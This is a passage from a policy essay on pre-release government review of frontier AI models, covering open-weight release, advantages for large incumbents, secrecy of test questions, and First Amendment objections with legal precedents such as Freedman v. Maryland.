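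A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it further. Review before release is therefore the last reliable chance to control such a model. The White House framework does not cover open models, although the 2024 Senate bill expressly included them.

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models. They argue that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. An American review also would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally capable model. These points support setting the threshold high enough that most open models need no review, but they don't justify exempting an open model that would need review if it were closed. The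 office should test a version of any open model above the threshold with its safeguards removed, and the developer should have to wait for the result before releasing the model.

### Advantages for established companies

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish its AI review framework. The biggest companies have read the rules, but open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Start-ups cannot prepare for tests they don't know about, and a company with friends in the administration may find it easier to get its customers approved.

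The biggest companies can also help the examiner, as Anthropic has by offering the government computing power, staff and testing tools. An agency with a small budget has good reason to accept, but it may then learn to test models in the way that suits one company. Competitors can influence the process too. A report from Amazon, which is Anthropic's partner but also develops its own models, led to Fable's removal. The report may have been sincere, but a regulator needs to check such a claim independently before acting on it.

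The government can justifiably keep the test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them or developers could train their models to pass. The threshold for coverage, the deadlines, the standard for approval and the right of appeal can be public. The government could also pay for the testing, so that a small developer would not need a large safety department to get a decision.

### Free-speech claims

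Because of the First Amendment, American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a final ruling on the question. According to Harvard Law Review, the export rules' exception for published software reflects the same concern for free access to information.

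The government would reply that it regulates what a model can do, not the ideas in it. A file of weights works more like a machine than a pamphlet, and few people read it. This argument is strongest for a hosted service that carries out cyberattacks on command and weaker for a researcher who publishes weights for others to study. Review before release matters most in the researcher's case.

Careful procedure would improve a law's chances in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before release only if the censor had to justify a ban, decided quickly and gave the distributor prompt access to a court. The 2024 Senate bill set deadlines, but it allowed nine months of internal proceedings, did not place the burden of proof on the government and had no special provision for quick court review. The FRONTIER Act does place that burden on the Secretary.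 Its weak point is the provisional order, which can keep a model offline for 45 days. During that time, the developer can go to court only with a constitutional claim. Letting a judge review the evidence within a week or two would make the power easier to defend and still let the Secretary act on the first day.
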